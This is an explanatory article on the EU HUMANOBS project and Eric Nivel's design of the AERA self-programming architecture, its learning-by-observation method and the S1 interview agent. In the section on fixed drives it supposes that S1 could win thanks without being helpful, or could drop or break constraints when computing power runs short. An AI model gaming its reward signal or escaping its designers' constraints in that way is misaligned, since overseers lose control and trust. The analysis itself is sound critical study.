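# Eric Nivel's role in HUMANOBS, the EU project on learning by observation

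## What was HUMANOBS, and who took part?

HUMANOBS ("Humanoids that Learn Socio-Communicative Skills by Observation") was a European research project in artificial intelligence that ran from January 2009 to June 2012. Six organisations in five countries took part, coordinated by Reykjavik University in Iceland. They set out to build an animated on-screen character that could learn to hold a conversation by watching people talk. "Socio-communicative skills" are the skills of face-to-face conversation, such as taking turns, pointing, looking at the right thing and giving relevant answers. Eric Nivel, a researcher at Reykjavik University, is the first author of the reports that describe the software behind the character.

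People use these skills without effort, but they are laborious to program. Speech, gesture and gaze overlap in time and depend on one another for their meaning, so a listener can't answer "What is this?" without seeing where the speaker is pointing. In the project description on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, the applicants warned that programming such behaviour by hand could take "decades of person-years". They proposed that the character should learn it instead. They also conceded that the necessary learning mechanisms were "well beyond the state of the art", so the partners had to invent them first.

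### The system in outline

In HUMANOBS, learning by observation meant that a program had to infer what each person was trying to achieve and which actions brought that about. It could then pursue the same goal with other objects in other places. A program that only replayed an interviewer's movements would point at the wrong spot if somebody moved the bottle on the table.

The team developed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA is a general-purpose control architecture, meaning a framework for a system that has goals, takes in data and issues commands. Nothing in the framework is specific to conversation. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues explain the three adjectives in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), the paper that presents the project's results. "Autocatalytic" is a term from chemistry for a set of things that produce one another, and here it means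 that the system keeps adding parts to its own program and deleting others simply by running. "Endogenous" means that its behaviour comes from its own goals and internal workings. An operator can give it instructions, which it weighs against what it already knows, but cannot steer it directly. "Reflective" means that the system can read a description of its own structure and rewrite it.

An AERA system holds most of its knowledge as models, which are small pieces of executable knowledge that link a cause pattern to an effect pattern. One of the simplest links the command "grab" to its effect, which is that the hand and the object it grabbed move together. The system can run this model forwards to predict that a cube the hand has just grabbed will go where the hand goes, or backwards to work out that it should issue the command "grab" to get hold of the cube. AERA learns largely by building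 such models, testing them and discarding the bad ones.

*Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), the project's main design report, states that no system can learn effectively from scratch when it faces the complexity of the real world. The programmers therefore write a seed, a small body of initial knowledge and goals, for each new field they want the system to work in. The report calls this seed the Masterplan.

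The team used AERA to build an agent called S1 and had it watch interviews. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a 2014 conference paper by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, lists what S1's seed contained: a few basic commands for the arms and for speech output, categories for sorting sensory data, and a few top-level goals, called drives. One drive was "pleasing the interviewer", which S1 could count as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

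Public accounts of the project tend to leave out the seed. In *Dr. Kristinn R. Thorisson and colleagues receive “Outstanding Paper” award* (2014), the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, directed by the project's coordinator, Kristinn Thórisson, said that S1 had learned to conduct an interview without "any information at all on how humans perform interviews". That is too strong. Nivel and colleagues were more careful in the award-winning paper, where they reported giving S1 no grammar but a small vocabulary of object types and "high-level information about the format" of the interaction. This information consisted of the two speakers' goals, which defined thanks or a further question as success.

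### Money and dates

The grant, number 231453, came from the Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), the EU's main research fund for 2007 to 2013. CORDIS lists HUMANOBS as a collaborative project under the call FP7-ICT-2007-3 and the topic "Cognitive systems, interaction, robotics". An unofficial copy of the CORDIS entry, headed *HUMANOBS*, lists a total cost of €3,111,729 and an EU contribution of €2,025,000. The partners' individual grants on CORDIS add up to exactly the second figure, which confirms it. By these figures, the EU paid about 65 per cent of the cost.

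The partners' own pages give different end dates for the project, but June 2012 is better supported. The copy of the CORDIS entry lists the project as running from 1 January 2009 to 30 June 2012, or 42 months. The Italian partner's project page, ISTC-CNR's *HUMANOBS*, puts both dates one day earlier. IIIM's *Humanobs and Kristinn R. Thórisson in Landinn* (2015), a note on an Icelandic television feature about the work, also gives June 2012. A Swiss university listing, USI's *HUMANOBS*, gives a duration of 36 months and an end date of 1 January 2012. IIIM calls HUMANOBS a three-year project in the same sentence that dates its end to June 2012, so a three-year plan with a six-month extension would explain both figures, though that is a guess.

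### The partners

HUMANOBS had six partners, listed below with their EU grants and the researchers who signed the 2013 design report. The CORDIS list is longer because it includes Reykjavik University twice, once as coordinator and once under an older entry that received no money.

| Partner | Research group | EU grant | Authors of the design report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reykjavik University, Iceland (coordinator) | CADIA | €606,410 | Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson, Helgi Helgason |
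| National Research Council (CNR), Italy | ISTC | €349,013 | Giovanni Pezzulo, Dimitri Ognibene |
| Technical University of Madrid, Spain | ASLAB | €328,313 | Manuel Rodriguez, Carlos Hernandez, Ricardo Sanz |
| University of Palermo, Italy | DINFO | €305,663 | Haris Dindo, Antonio Chella |
| University of Applied Sciences of Southern Switzerland (SUPSI) | IDSIA | €236,138 | Bas Steunebrink, Jürgen Schmidhuber |
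| Communicative Machines Ltd, United Kingdom | private company | €199,463 | none |

Thórisson led the whole project. It is less certain who led the other groups, because CORDIS names only administrative contacts for them. Sanz, in Madrid, is the only one of these contacts who also signed the design report. The others include Faustino Gomez for the Swiss partner and Thor List for Communicative Machines.

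Thórisson had worked on conversational machines for more than a decade before the project began. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Communicative Humanoids* (1996), presented a computational model of dialogue skills. One of his supervisors was Richard Bolt, known for "Put-That-There", a 1980 system that let users move shapes around a screen by speaking and pointing. At Reykjavik, Thórisson co-founded CADIA, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents, and he contributed to dialogue abilities for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO. In 2004 he and his students published a method for building conversational systems from many separate, hand-designed modules that exchange messages. HUMANOBS was in large part a move away from this approach. Thórisson had come to argue that general intelligence would require systems too complex for human teams to build by hand,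 and that engineers should instead design the conditions under which a system builds itself.

Sanz and Hernandez in Madrid worked on the control of autonomous systems. AERA takes from them the idea of integrated cognitive control, in which a system controls its own internal processes in the same way that it controls things in the outside world. IDSIA, an artificial intelligence laboratory near Lugano, is run jointly by SUPSI and the university USI, which is why USI lists the project even though CORDIS does not count USI as a partner. ISTC is the Italian research council's institute for cognitive science, where Ognibene studied how an artificial agent can direct its attention. DINFO was Palermo's department of computer engineering.

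*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the partners on its title page along with two more Icelandic institutions, which received no share of the EU grant. IIIM is Thórisson's second affiliation, and the Human Behavior Laboratory at the University of Iceland is Gudberg Jonsson's. Jonsson had published with Thórisson on T-pattern analysis, a statistical method for finding sequences of events that recur with similar timing. The team used this method to compare S1's behaviour with that of people.

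The partners divided the work into packages, and Nivel and colleagues describe AERA's design as partly an integration of what those packages produced. Two packages tested their ideas on video games. The package on reasoning used Pong, a bat-and-ball game that depends on timing and requires hardly any planning. The package on imitation learning used Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where the challenge was to infer a player's goals from the visible moves. Each study used its own architecture, but most of the results went into AERA.

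### The promised television host

According to the CORDIS description, the applicants committed to demonstrating a system that would control a virtual television host, which could interview human users and run a ten-minute programme. The system would communicate through speech and gestures of the face, body, arm and hand. It would learn increasingly complex skills by watching and imitating people, and by the end of the project those skills would be "comparable to an average human television show host". A "thorough, formal method" would establish whether it had succeeded.

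This was a bold promise, since by the applicants' own account the field did not yet have the necessary learning methods. It was also loosely worded, with no test for when a machine had matched an average television host, who improvises, handles awkward guests and talks about whatever comes up. The interviews S1 later conducted were much narrower, with a vocabulary of 100 words and recycling as the only topic.

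The engineers cared less about television than the description suggests. Nivel and colleagues write that they chose conversation "only because" it poses technical problems that put a real-time system under stress. They wanted an architecture that would work in any field of similar complexity. They said they were not trying to model the human mind, and they took their working definition of intelligence from the researcher Pei Wang, who defines it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. IIIM later described the project's aim more grandly, as "a system with universal intelligence". HUMANOBS could therefore be judged from the start by at least two standards, how convincing its host was and how general its architecture was. A system could do well on one and poorly on the other, because a convincing host might rely on tricks that were useless elsewhere and a truly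 general architecture might still produce a dull host.

### Technical objectives and working limits

The design report divides the project's aim into three technical objectives. The first was an architecture that reconfigures itself. AERA does this by constantly building, integrating and revising models. Models make up nearly all of the system, so changing them changes the program.

The second objective was a system that generates specifications for skills from what it observes. Programmers normally start with a specification, which states what the software should achieve, and then write an implementation, the steps that achieve it. This system had to produce both, inferring the goals from people's behaviour and finding ways to achieve them by watching how people did so.

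The third was to reproduce the observed skills and use them again. Nivel and colleagues point to two difficulties. Each skill is tied to the situation in which the system learned it, so the system must recognise when to use it and when not to. The skills can also all run at the same time, so something has to put them in order, or the character might start answering a question before it is finished.

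The team also limited the system's hardware and response time. It could use at most eight computing nodes, each with eight processor cores and 8 GB of memory. It had to respond within 0.5 to 5 seconds, which the team considered reasonable compared with the delays in human communication. The upper limit was lenient, since five seconds is a long silence in a television interview. The system was also "soft" real-time, meaning that it was supposed to respond on time but this was not guaranteed. Its behaviour did not have to be optimal.

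Machines other than those eight nodes handled input and output, including most of the speech recognition, which ran as fixed software outside AERA. The system therefore could not learn to recognise speech better. It could only filter the recogniser's output, for instance by discarding a word that made no sense given what it expected.

The design report's requirements for when the system should learn were less demanding than the public description of the project. The applicants had described agents that learn "on the job", during live social situations. The report allows the system to learn in dedicated sessions, as a passive observer, and to integrate the new knowledge while idle.

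Other, stricter requirements were that the system pursue several goals at once, drop a task for a more urgent one and return to it later, and cope with events its programmers had not foreseen, although the team assumed that the environment would change only gradually. The hardest requirement was that performance stay constant however complicated the surroundings became and however much the system had already learned. Nivel and colleagues define performance as the number of goals achieved, adjusted for their importance.

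## What did Eric Nivel contribute to the design?

Nivel was probably AERA's main designer, although the project's documents don't clearly separate his ideas from Thórisson's. The title pages of the two 2013 reports place Nivel at CADIA in Reykjavik but don't give job titles. He is listed first of twelve authors on the design report and first of thirteen on *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. Neither list is alphabetical, and in computer science the first author usually did most of the work.

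Nivel and Thórisson also jointly produced a speech-analysis program, a paper on self-programming, the language Replicode and the specification of S1's seed. The order of their names is weaker evidence here because it is also alphabetical, but the publisher's page for their paper *Self-Programming* (2009) lists Nivel as the corresponding author.

Thórisson's separate contribution is easier to identify. He alone wrote the main papers on systems that build themselves, an approach he called "constructivist" AI. In *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*, Nivel and Thórisson (2013) cite this work as the approach they followed in creating Replicode. Sanz and Wang shared the interest in self-programming and co-signed a journal editorial on it, *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012). Most likely,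 Thórisson supplied the general method and led the project, while Nivel led the work of turning the method into an architecture. The papers use "we" throughout, so it is hard to be more precise.

### Self-programming

The 2009 paper opens with the example of a Mars rover. If an alien waved its tentacles in front of the cameras, people on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would carry on, unable to respond until engineers uploaded new software. Nivel and Thórisson wanted a machine that could write such software itself, within the limits of its hardware, energy and time.

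They built the idea on two kinds of closure. One is operational closure, which comes from the biologist Francisco Varela, who described certain systems as networks of processes that keep regenerating their own parts. In software, the parts are programs that write or modify other programs. A system has operational closure when it maintains and extends its own components by running.

That alone would produce a program that keeps changing without a purpose. Semantic closure means that the system also observes its changes and steers them toward a purpose. To do this, it needs models of its own programs, covering what each one does, what it needs to run and whether it has worked. An organism's purpose is to survive, but "death is no threat to a computer", as the authors put it, so a machine's purpose has to be its mission.

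Much of this groundwork was in place before the other HUMANOBS partners could have influenced it. The conference took place in March 2009, two months after the project started, and the paper already describes a "fully implemented" forerunner called Ikon Flux. Programs in Ikon Flux all ran in parallel, reacted to patterns in a shared memory and had a limited lifespan. Ikon Flux recorded each program's execution where other programs could read it. It had no ready-made planner or long-term memory, because its designers wanted such functions to come from many small programs. AERA kept all these features.

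In the design report, Nivel and colleagues explain that "autocatalytic" in AERA's name refers to operational closure and "reflective" to semantic closure, while "endogenous" applies to both because the processes behind them are internal. In 2009, Nivel and Thórisson expected the machine to reconstruct its own motivations along with its goals and behaviour, but AERA's designers did not allow it to change its motivations.

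### Replicode, Prosodica and the seed

Self-programming needed a language that a machine could read and write. Nivel and Thórisson argue that a program would need a formal model of the hardware, operating system and code libraries to work out the purpose of ordinary source code, and that no such model is available. Replicode avoids the problem by keeping its programs short and uniform.

AERA stores all its knowledge in the same form, the model, because nobody can know in advance what kinds of information it will encounter. The models are small and AERA checks them often, because it must drop faulty knowledge before building on it.

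A less obvious decision was to use the same models for predicting and planning. Nivel and Thórisson reason that observation can test a prediction directly, but a plan can fail even when the knowledge behind it is sound, because the system may have chosen badly among its options. Planning knowledge stored separately would therefore go untested. If the system uses the same models for both, every test of a prediction also tests the knowledge behind its plans.

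The executive, the fixed program that runs Replicode, also records each operation as a new input, so the system can model its own behaviour the way it models a moving hand. Nivel and Thórisson decided against building on a similar 1991 proposal by Drescher because it lacked such a record, had no way to cope with scarce resources and used a control mechanism unsuited to parallel work in real time.

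Prosodica is a smaller contribution, and the pair described it in a 2008 report, before HUMANOBS began. It tracks prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, as a person talks. Nivel and colleagues report that in S1's interviews it marked the boundaries between sound and silence to within 16 to 32 milliseconds and measured pitch six times a second. The speech recogniser's time stamps for words could be off by about 100 milliseconds, so Prosodica gave S1 a more precise record of when somebody had stopped talking, which matters for taking turns.

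The 2013 seed specification sets out the hand-written knowledge that S1 started with. It matters for judging the project's results, because S1 did not have to learn anything Nivel and Thórisson had already put in the seed.

### The prototype

Before the final system, the team built a prototype to check that AERA's main processes could work together. The design has two parts. The Domain System acts in the world, which here means taking part in a conversation. The Meta-System modifies the Domain System by adding, revising and compressing models.

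The Meta-System could in principle improve in the same way, since it has the same structure. The team kept it fixed in the prototype because they "did not want to evolve both systems at the same time". They also left out compression and wrote the attention mechanism by hand.

Two avatars faced each other across a table with objects on it, and either a person or the machine could control each one. The seed contained commands for moving, grasping, speaking, pointing and looking, and one top-level goal, that the interviewer should thank the interviewee. The team did not expect the system to learn words or grammar, so they wrote programs that turned sentences into goals. "Put a blue cube there" became a goal about a goal: the speaker wants the listener to want a blue cube in that place.

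Nivel and colleagues ran four sessions. In the table, "patterns" are groups of facts that the system treats as a unit, such as an object's colour, type and position.

| Session | What the system did | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Motor babbling | Acted alone, pursuing random goals that hand-written programs injected | Six models of its own actions, for example that "grab" works when the hand is where the object is, and two patterns |
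| 2. Observation | Watched two people hold an interview | Two models of how the interviewee earns thanks, and six patterns that speech refers to |
| 3. Interviewee | Carried out a person's commands | Nothing new |
| 4. Interviewer | Gave a person tasks from a hand-written list | Nothing new |

The second session was the real test of learning by observation. The system learned that the interviewer says thank you when the interviewee pursues a goal the interviewer wanted them to pursue. Nivel and colleagues are reluctant to call this imitation, since the system did not mimic anyone's movements but found that adopting the interviewee's goal would achieve its own. Still, the seed supplied much of what this required by defining thanks as success and translating commands into goals.

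The fourth session showed that the system had no basis for making up its own list of tasks, because nothing it had observed explained why the interviewer asked for those particular ones.

Nivel and colleagues report that the system learned 16 of its 21 models and patterns (76 per cent), or 8 (38 per cent) if eight patterns that the programmers rewrote are counted as hand-written. The system had learned those eight, but the hand-written speech programs had to refer to them by name, and the system's own names for them were machine-generated. The programmers therefore deleted them and rewrote them by hand. Nivel and colleagues concede that the need to parse speech "greatly diminished" the benefits they had expected. Even the lower figure overstates how much of the system was learned, since neither count includes the hand-written programs for speech, attention and planning.

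### From the prototype to AERA

The final version kept the prototype's principles but replaced much of its code. The team rebuilt the reasoning engine almost entirely to make it faster. They let the system represent times as intervals, since sensors do not always report regularly. They also added reasoning from an observed effect back to a possible cause.

Model-building became more efficient too. The prototype had to compare each new model with the existing ones to remove duplicates. AERA first sets aside the events that its existing models already explain, so duplicates do not arise. The team also added the compression step, called compaction, which replaces chains of models that reliably run the same way with faster compiled code and restores the originals if circumstances change.

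AERA also handles top-level goals differently from the prototype. In the prototype, a program deleted the top-level goal once the system had achieved it, so that the system would not pursue it forever. AERA instead has drives that hand-written programs keep renewing, so the system can try again after a failure and keep attending to lasting needs, such as maintaining its energy supply.

The team dropped motor babbling because it depended on goals that programmers had made up for the purpose, and they had not yet found a principled way for the system to generate its own. As a result, S1 started with knowledge that the prototype had learned for itself. Nivel and colleagues report that S1's seed already contained models of what "grab" and "move" do.

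AERA also drew on the partners' work. Sanz's integrated cognitive control is why the Meta-System can treat the Domain System as another thing to control. Pezzulo, at the Italian research council, had worked on architectures made of schemas, which pair a prediction with a choice of action. The prototype produced such pairs by linking models. Dindo, in Palermo, was studying how a robot might learn words, which could eventually make the hand-written speech programs unnecessary.

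Nivel and colleagues describe the Pong and Sokoban work as feasibility studies. The Sokoban study covered inferring goals and also choosing the next move, which is easier to examine in a game that changes one step at a time. The report does not specify which partner ran each study or which parts of AERA came from each one.

### Bounded recursive self-improvement

AERA improves itself by revising its models. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system adds models that might explain the outcome, and it later deletes those that predict badly. The process is recursive in the sense that better models lead to better plans, which direct the system's attention to more relevant events. The system then learns better models from those events.

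Nivel and colleagues call this "bounded" because the system must meet the requirements and constraints of its mission, is never allowed to rewrite certain parts of its architecture, and has limited time, memory, computing power and knowledge.

In 2013, Nivel and colleagues contrasted AERA with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by their co-author Schmidhuber that nobody had yet built. A Gödel machine consists of a program that solves tasks and another that searches for improvements. It may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is better, by its original measure of success, than continuing to search. It must also prove that all later rewrites will remain beneficial.

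Nivel and Thórisson had already rejected proof-based rewriting in 2009. A proof would require a complete set of axioms for both the environment and the machine itself, and they considered modern hardware and operating systems too complex and changeable to describe that way. AERA relies on experience instead. It keeps the best models available, "not the best possible", with no guarantee that a change is an improvement.

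Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA nevertheless needs no protection against destructive rewrites, because each change is tiny and a new model has little influence until enough of its predictions have come true. This argument is persuasive when the new model competes with established ones, but less so when it offers the only way to reach an urgent goal, because the system then has nothing better to choose. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, which is that the rewrites will be useless if the environment is too deceptive or hostile.

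### What the fixed drives leave open

AERA is never allowed to rewrite certain parts of itself, including the part that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues exclude that part because a system that could change its motivations might escape its designers' constraints. In *Machines with Autonomy & General Intelligence*, Thórisson likewise assumes that a designer supplies an agent's drives, much as evolution gave living things the drives to survive and reproduce. How much protection AERA's restriction offers depends on what else stays fixed.

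The system derives learned sub-goals from models that change constantly, and it is designed to find new ways to satisfy a drive.

The hand-written links between observations and drives are a harder case. No sensor can detect whether a drive such as "keep operating successfully" is being met, so programmers write top-level models that tie it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. S1's seed for the second experiment linked thanks or a new question to pleasing the interviewer. It also rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, and the interviewee for speaking.

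Nivel and colleagues count top-level models as part of the system's motivation, which suggests that the ban on rewriting covers them. However, their account of how AERA deletes unreliable models makes no exception for hand-written ones, and according to the design report, the Meta-System may modify the seed. A link can also be poor even if it never changes. For example, if S1 had found a way to get thanked without being helpful, it would have satisfied its drive, and the seed's definition of success would not have counted this against it.

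AERA can also lower the priority of some drives, or switch them off, when computing power runs short. Nivel and Thórisson write that the system can choose to ignore the least essential drives, provided it has the necessary knowledge, which it may have learned. This makes sense for minor tasks, but a drive can also express a constraint, and a constraint gives little protection if the system drops it when computing power is short. The protection then depends largely on the priorities that the programmers set.

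In the design report, Nivel and colleagues write that AERA makes its best effort to achieve its goals, with no guarantee of success. They add that, for critical uses, significant work remains to ensure that the system does not violate its designers' constraints. Preventing AERA from rewriting its motivations may stop it from changing a constraint, but it could still break one.

The word "recursive" also applies to S1 only in a limited sense. S1 could improve its knowledge, and through that its choice of what to learn next, but not its method of learning, because its procedures for learning and planning were fixed. The team had given AERA the means to model its own operation and adjust its control settings, for example by requiring more reliable models when it was overloaded. They report that this function worked, but S1 did not use it.

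The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests. Nivel and colleagues say that they would have to show that the approach scales up before claiming bounded self-improvement in general, and that it was too early to assess whether it does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), distinguishes "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism by which it improves. By that definition, S1's self-improvement is bounded.

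## How did the system learn by watching people?

AERA learned from surprises, which were predictions that failed or goals that were achieved unexpectedly. As it watched two people talk, it responded to each surprise by searching the preceding seconds for a possible cause and writing new models to explain it.

### Facts and models

AERA records every observation as a fact, which consists of some content (such as "object 12 is blue"), the time interval in which it holds, and a likelihood between 0 and 1. Direct observations have a likelihood of 1, and predictions have a lower one. The likelihood is an estimate of certainty that the system uses to compare facts. Nivel and Thórisson (2013) warn in *Replicode*, the specification of AERA's programming language, that it "is not a probability". AERA also has counter-facts, which record that something did not happen during an interval.

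The prototype learned patterns called composite states, each of which groups several facts into a unit. A composite state holds only while all its parts hold, and it is only as likely as its least certain part.

A model's cause and effect are called its left-hand and right-hand patterns. They contain variables instead of specific values, so a model learned from one cube can apply to another. Equations called guards calculate the values on one side from those on the other. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review comparing AERA with Drescher's earlier work, lists the same three parts and calls the models schemas.

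Take a model of a moving hand whose guard is "new position = old position + speed × time". If the hand is at 10 cm and moves at 5 cm per second, the model predicts that it will be at 20 cm two seconds later. If the system has the goal of getting the hand to 20 cm in two seconds, it can solve the same equation for speed and adopt the sub-goal of moving at 5 cm per second. (These figures are invented.)

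Forward chaining runs a model from cause to effect, and backward chaining runs it from effect to cause. When backward chaining starts from an observation instead of a goal, it produces an assumption that the cause probably occurred.

### From drives to actions

The first goals came from the drives. Hand-written models turned S1's drive to please the interviewer into the goal of hearing "thank you" or a new question. Other models turned that goal into sub-goals, and so on down to commands that the character's body could carry out.

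Many models work only in certain circumstances. AERA represents these circumstances as pre-conditions, which are themselves models. A positive pre-condition predicts that another model will succeed, and a negative one predicts that it will fail. When both kinds apply, AERA compares the likelihoods of the strongest positive and the strongest negative pre-condition. If a model's pre-conditions are not met, it still makes its prediction, but silently, so that no other program acts on it. If the silent prediction comes true, the pre-conditions were wrong and the system can learn from the error.

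There are often several ways to reach a goal, so AERA tests sub-goals in simulation. It runs its models forwards as if it had achieved a sub-goal, to predict how this would affect its other goals. It drops the sub-goal if achieving it would prevent it from achieving a more valuable goal, or if there is a better way to get the same result.

The system could use what it learned from watching others because its models did not need to specify who was acting. Nivel and colleagues explain that each goal in the prototype carried a label for the person pursuing it, but models responded to the goal regardless of who that person was. A model learned from watching the interviewee therefore also worked when the system became the interviewee. If something turned out to be true of only one person, the system could add a pre-condition.

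### How a surprise becomes a model

Whenever AERA adopts a goal or makes a prediction, it creates a small program called a pattern extractor, which collects events in case the outcome needs explaining. For conversation, Nivel and colleagues limited this collection to the last five seconds, which they thought roughly matched human attention. If the outcome is a surprise, the extractor works through the following steps:

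1. It stops if an existing model had already predicted the outcome.
2. It discards events that have already triggered a model or become part of a composite state.
3. It puts the remaining events in order of time and builds a candidate model from each one, with that event as the cause and the surprise as the effect. If several events overlap in time, it combines them into a composite state.
4. It replaces particular values with variables and looks for guards that connect the two sides.
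5. If a variable is still unexplained, it turns the next older event into a pre-condition that supplies the missing value.
6. It deletes any model that cannot calculate when its effect is due, because the system would have no way of checking its predictions.

After a failed prediction, the procedure produces negative pre-conditions, which tell the system when not to rely on the model that failed.

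Nivel and colleagues describe this process as closer to guessing than to proving. Their rule of thumb is "time precedence indicates causality", meaning that whatever came before the surprise might have caused it. The second step prevents duplicate models, but it could also hide a real cause, because an event that has already triggered one model can't be used to explain anything else.

The design report describes a narrower search, in which the extractor starts from the most recent remaining event and checks only events that share a value with the surprise, such as the same object or position. An alarm followed by a flashing light would not qualify, since the two share no value. Nivel and colleagues therefore added a second kind of extractor without this restriction. It checks only events that all the ordinary extractors have collected, which keeps the search manageable.

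### One exchange in an interview

Suppose an interviewer says "put it there" and points to a spot on the table. The interviewee puts a blue cube there, and the interviewer says "thank you". The first experiment consisted of exchanges like this, and the procedure would deal with one roughly as follows.

S1 already has the goal of hearing "thank you", so a pattern extractor is collecting events when the thanks arrive, which no model had predicted. It has collected the interviewer's words, the pointing gesture and the cube's arrival at its new position. The word "there" overlaps with the gesture, so the two form a composite state.

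In one candidate model, an object arriving at a position leads to thanks. But the words "thank you" contain no position, so the model can't specify where the object should go. The extractor then uses the next older event, the pointing gesture, as a pre-condition, because it does contain a position. Together, the two models predict that if the interviewer points to a spot, putting an object there will lead to thanks. Because the spot and the object are variables, the models also apply to a red sphere at the other end of the table.

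When S1 later plays the interviewee, it runs these models backwards. To be thanked, it needs the cube on the spot, which requires first having the cube in its hand, so it issues the command "grab".

The extractor would also produce worse candidate models from the same exchange. For example, if the interviewee looked up after putting the cube down, S1 would also build a model in which looking up leads to thanks. A single exchange provides no evidence for one explanation over the other.

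The prototype had two models of how to earn thanks, one of which was a pre-condition on the other. These were more general and could apply to any request, because neither included cubes or positions.

### Which models survive

AERA scores each model by its reliability:

reliability = correct predictions ÷ (total predictions + 1)

The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a new model from scoring highly on little evidence, and it keeps any model from reaching 1. A model that has been right on its only prediction has a reliability of 1/2, and one that has been right on all nine of its predictions has 9/10.

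For each prediction, AERA creates a monitor that waits for the predicted event until the deadline. If nothing relevant has happened by then, the prediction counts as a failure. A model whose reliability falls below one threshold can make only silent predictions, which gives it a chance to recover. If its reliability falls below a lower threshold, AERA deletes the model.

A model with a long record would respond slowly to change, since a few new failures hardly affect the average of a thousand cases. AERA therefore scales long records down to a fixed number of cases when it decides whether to suspend or restore a model. According to the design report, AERA also protects models that have proved reliable. If one starts to fail, the system treats this as a sign that circumstances have changed and sets the model aside until it works again.

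### Learning which details matter

New models are usually too general, because their variables match almost anything. AERA narrows them with pre-conditions taken from past cases and then broadens those pre-conditions as cases accumulate. Nivel and colleagues illustrate this with a system that wants to know which bus goes to Reykjavik University. Its initial model predicts that any bus will, whatever its colour, line number or licence plate. It then observes four buses:

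| Colour | Line | Licence plate | Went to the university? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 19 | SX445 | Yes |
| Yellow | 19 | KH203 | Yes |
| Yellow | 14 | PK238 | No |
| Yellow | 15 | UH714 | No |

After the first bus, the system adds a positive pre-condition that matches only that colour, line and plate. The second bus differs only in its plate, so the system adds a broader pre-condition for yellow buses on line 19 with any plate. The broader pre-condition accounts for two successes out of two, so its reliability is 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2/3.

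The two failures lead to a negative pre-condition, that yellow buses in general do not go to the university. It accounts for two of the four cases, so its reliability is 2 ÷ (4 + 1) = 2/5. The line 19 pre-condition also falls from 2/3 to 2/5, although neither of the failed buses was a 19. This result is possible only if the denominator includes all four buses, so the score measures how much of the bus model's record a pre-condition explains. The ordinary formula would count only the cases in which the pre-condition applied, and line 19 would stay at 2/3.

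The rule against yellow buses would also exclude line 19, so the system adds an exception for that line. The system keeps or discards these competing pre-conditions based on further observations.

The system can then simplify its models. Once it has treated the licence plate as irrelevant, it stops looking for plates. The original model needs a plate and can no longer run, so when a number 19 next reaches the university, this counts as an unexpected success. The system then builds a new model that contains only colour and line number and can replace four others. Colour remains because all the buses were yellow. The system would need to see a 19 in another colour to learn that colour doesn't matter.

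### Attention as scheduling

AERA does not have time to run every model on every input, so a first filter discards inputs that share no value with any current goal or prediction. Each remaining match between an input and a program becomes a job. The scheduler runs the jobs with the highest priority first, so in practice the system's attention goes to whatever those jobs are processing.

Priority depends partly on the expected value of the input, which AERA calculates as follows:

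| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Latest deadline − current time |
| Urgency | 1 − time horizon ÷ (longest time horizon among all inputs + U) |
| Likelihood of a prediction | Reliabilities of all the models in the chain that produced it, multiplied together |
| Expected value | Urgency × likelihood |

U is a positive number, set in advance, that keeps the urgency of the most distant input above zero.

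Suppose, with invented figures, that the system makes two predictions, one due within 2 seconds and the other within 8, and that U is 2. The nearer prediction has an urgency of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and the later one 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. If each comes from a chain of two models with reliabilities of 2/3 and 9/10, each has a likelihood of 0.6. The expected value is therefore 0.48 for the nearer prediction and 0.12 for the later one. A direct observation, with a likelihood of 1, would have an expected value of only 0.2 if its deadline were 8 seconds away, so an uncertain prediction can come before a certain fact if it is more urgent.

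AERA adjusts a goal's likelihood to account for other ways the goal might come about. If the system already expects the interviewer to say "thank you", it gains little by working towards that, so the goal's expected value falls.

AERA sets a job's priority by multiplying the expected value of the input by the utility of the model. When a model runs forwards, its utility is the value of its best unachieved goal divided by the value of the best such goal of any model. If that ratio were one half, the job for the nearer prediction would have a priority of 0.24. When a model runs backwards, its utility depends in the same way on its predictions. The system therefore spends its time on predictions that matter to its goals and on goals it has some chance of reaching.

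Low-priority jobs, which follow up less promising ideas, wait until there is computing power to spare and may never run. The same ranking influences learning, because pattern extractors are more likely to collect events that match useful models. The system gives events that match no model a small default value so that it does not overlook everything unfamiliar.

Scheduling also helped S1 understand language. Nivel and colleagues report that S1 learned to interpret "it" in "put it there" as the object receiving the most attention, which was the object of its most valuable goals.

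The urgency formula compares each deadline with the most distant one in the system, so a single long-term input can shrink the differences in urgency between all the others. In the example above, an input due in 98 seconds would raise the two urgencies to 0.98 and 0.92. The published formula also assigns an urgency of 1 to an input whose deadline has passed, while the accompanying text gives it zero. The designers surely intended zero, since the scheduler is supposed to cancel jobs for such inputs.

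### Where the method breaks down

AERA can learn only from causes that it observes. If an interviewer says "thank you" because a producer has signalled that time is up, and S1 cannot see the producer, S1 will look for the cause in what the interviewee just did. It also cannot learn from a cause that occurred before the extractor began collecting events. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes are difficult for the system.

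AERA also has trouble with relations other than cause and effect, such as two objects being similar or two actions being equivalent. Wang designed his reasoning system, NARS, to detect such relations and draw analogies. Nivel and colleagues concede that NARS is better at abstraction than AERA, but they consider it less suited to real-time control because time is not central to its logic.

AERA can learn only guards that are linear equations, of the form y = ax + b. These can describe a hand moving at a steady speed. The height of a thrown ball follows a curve, which the system could only approximate by applying linear equations repeatedly over short steps.

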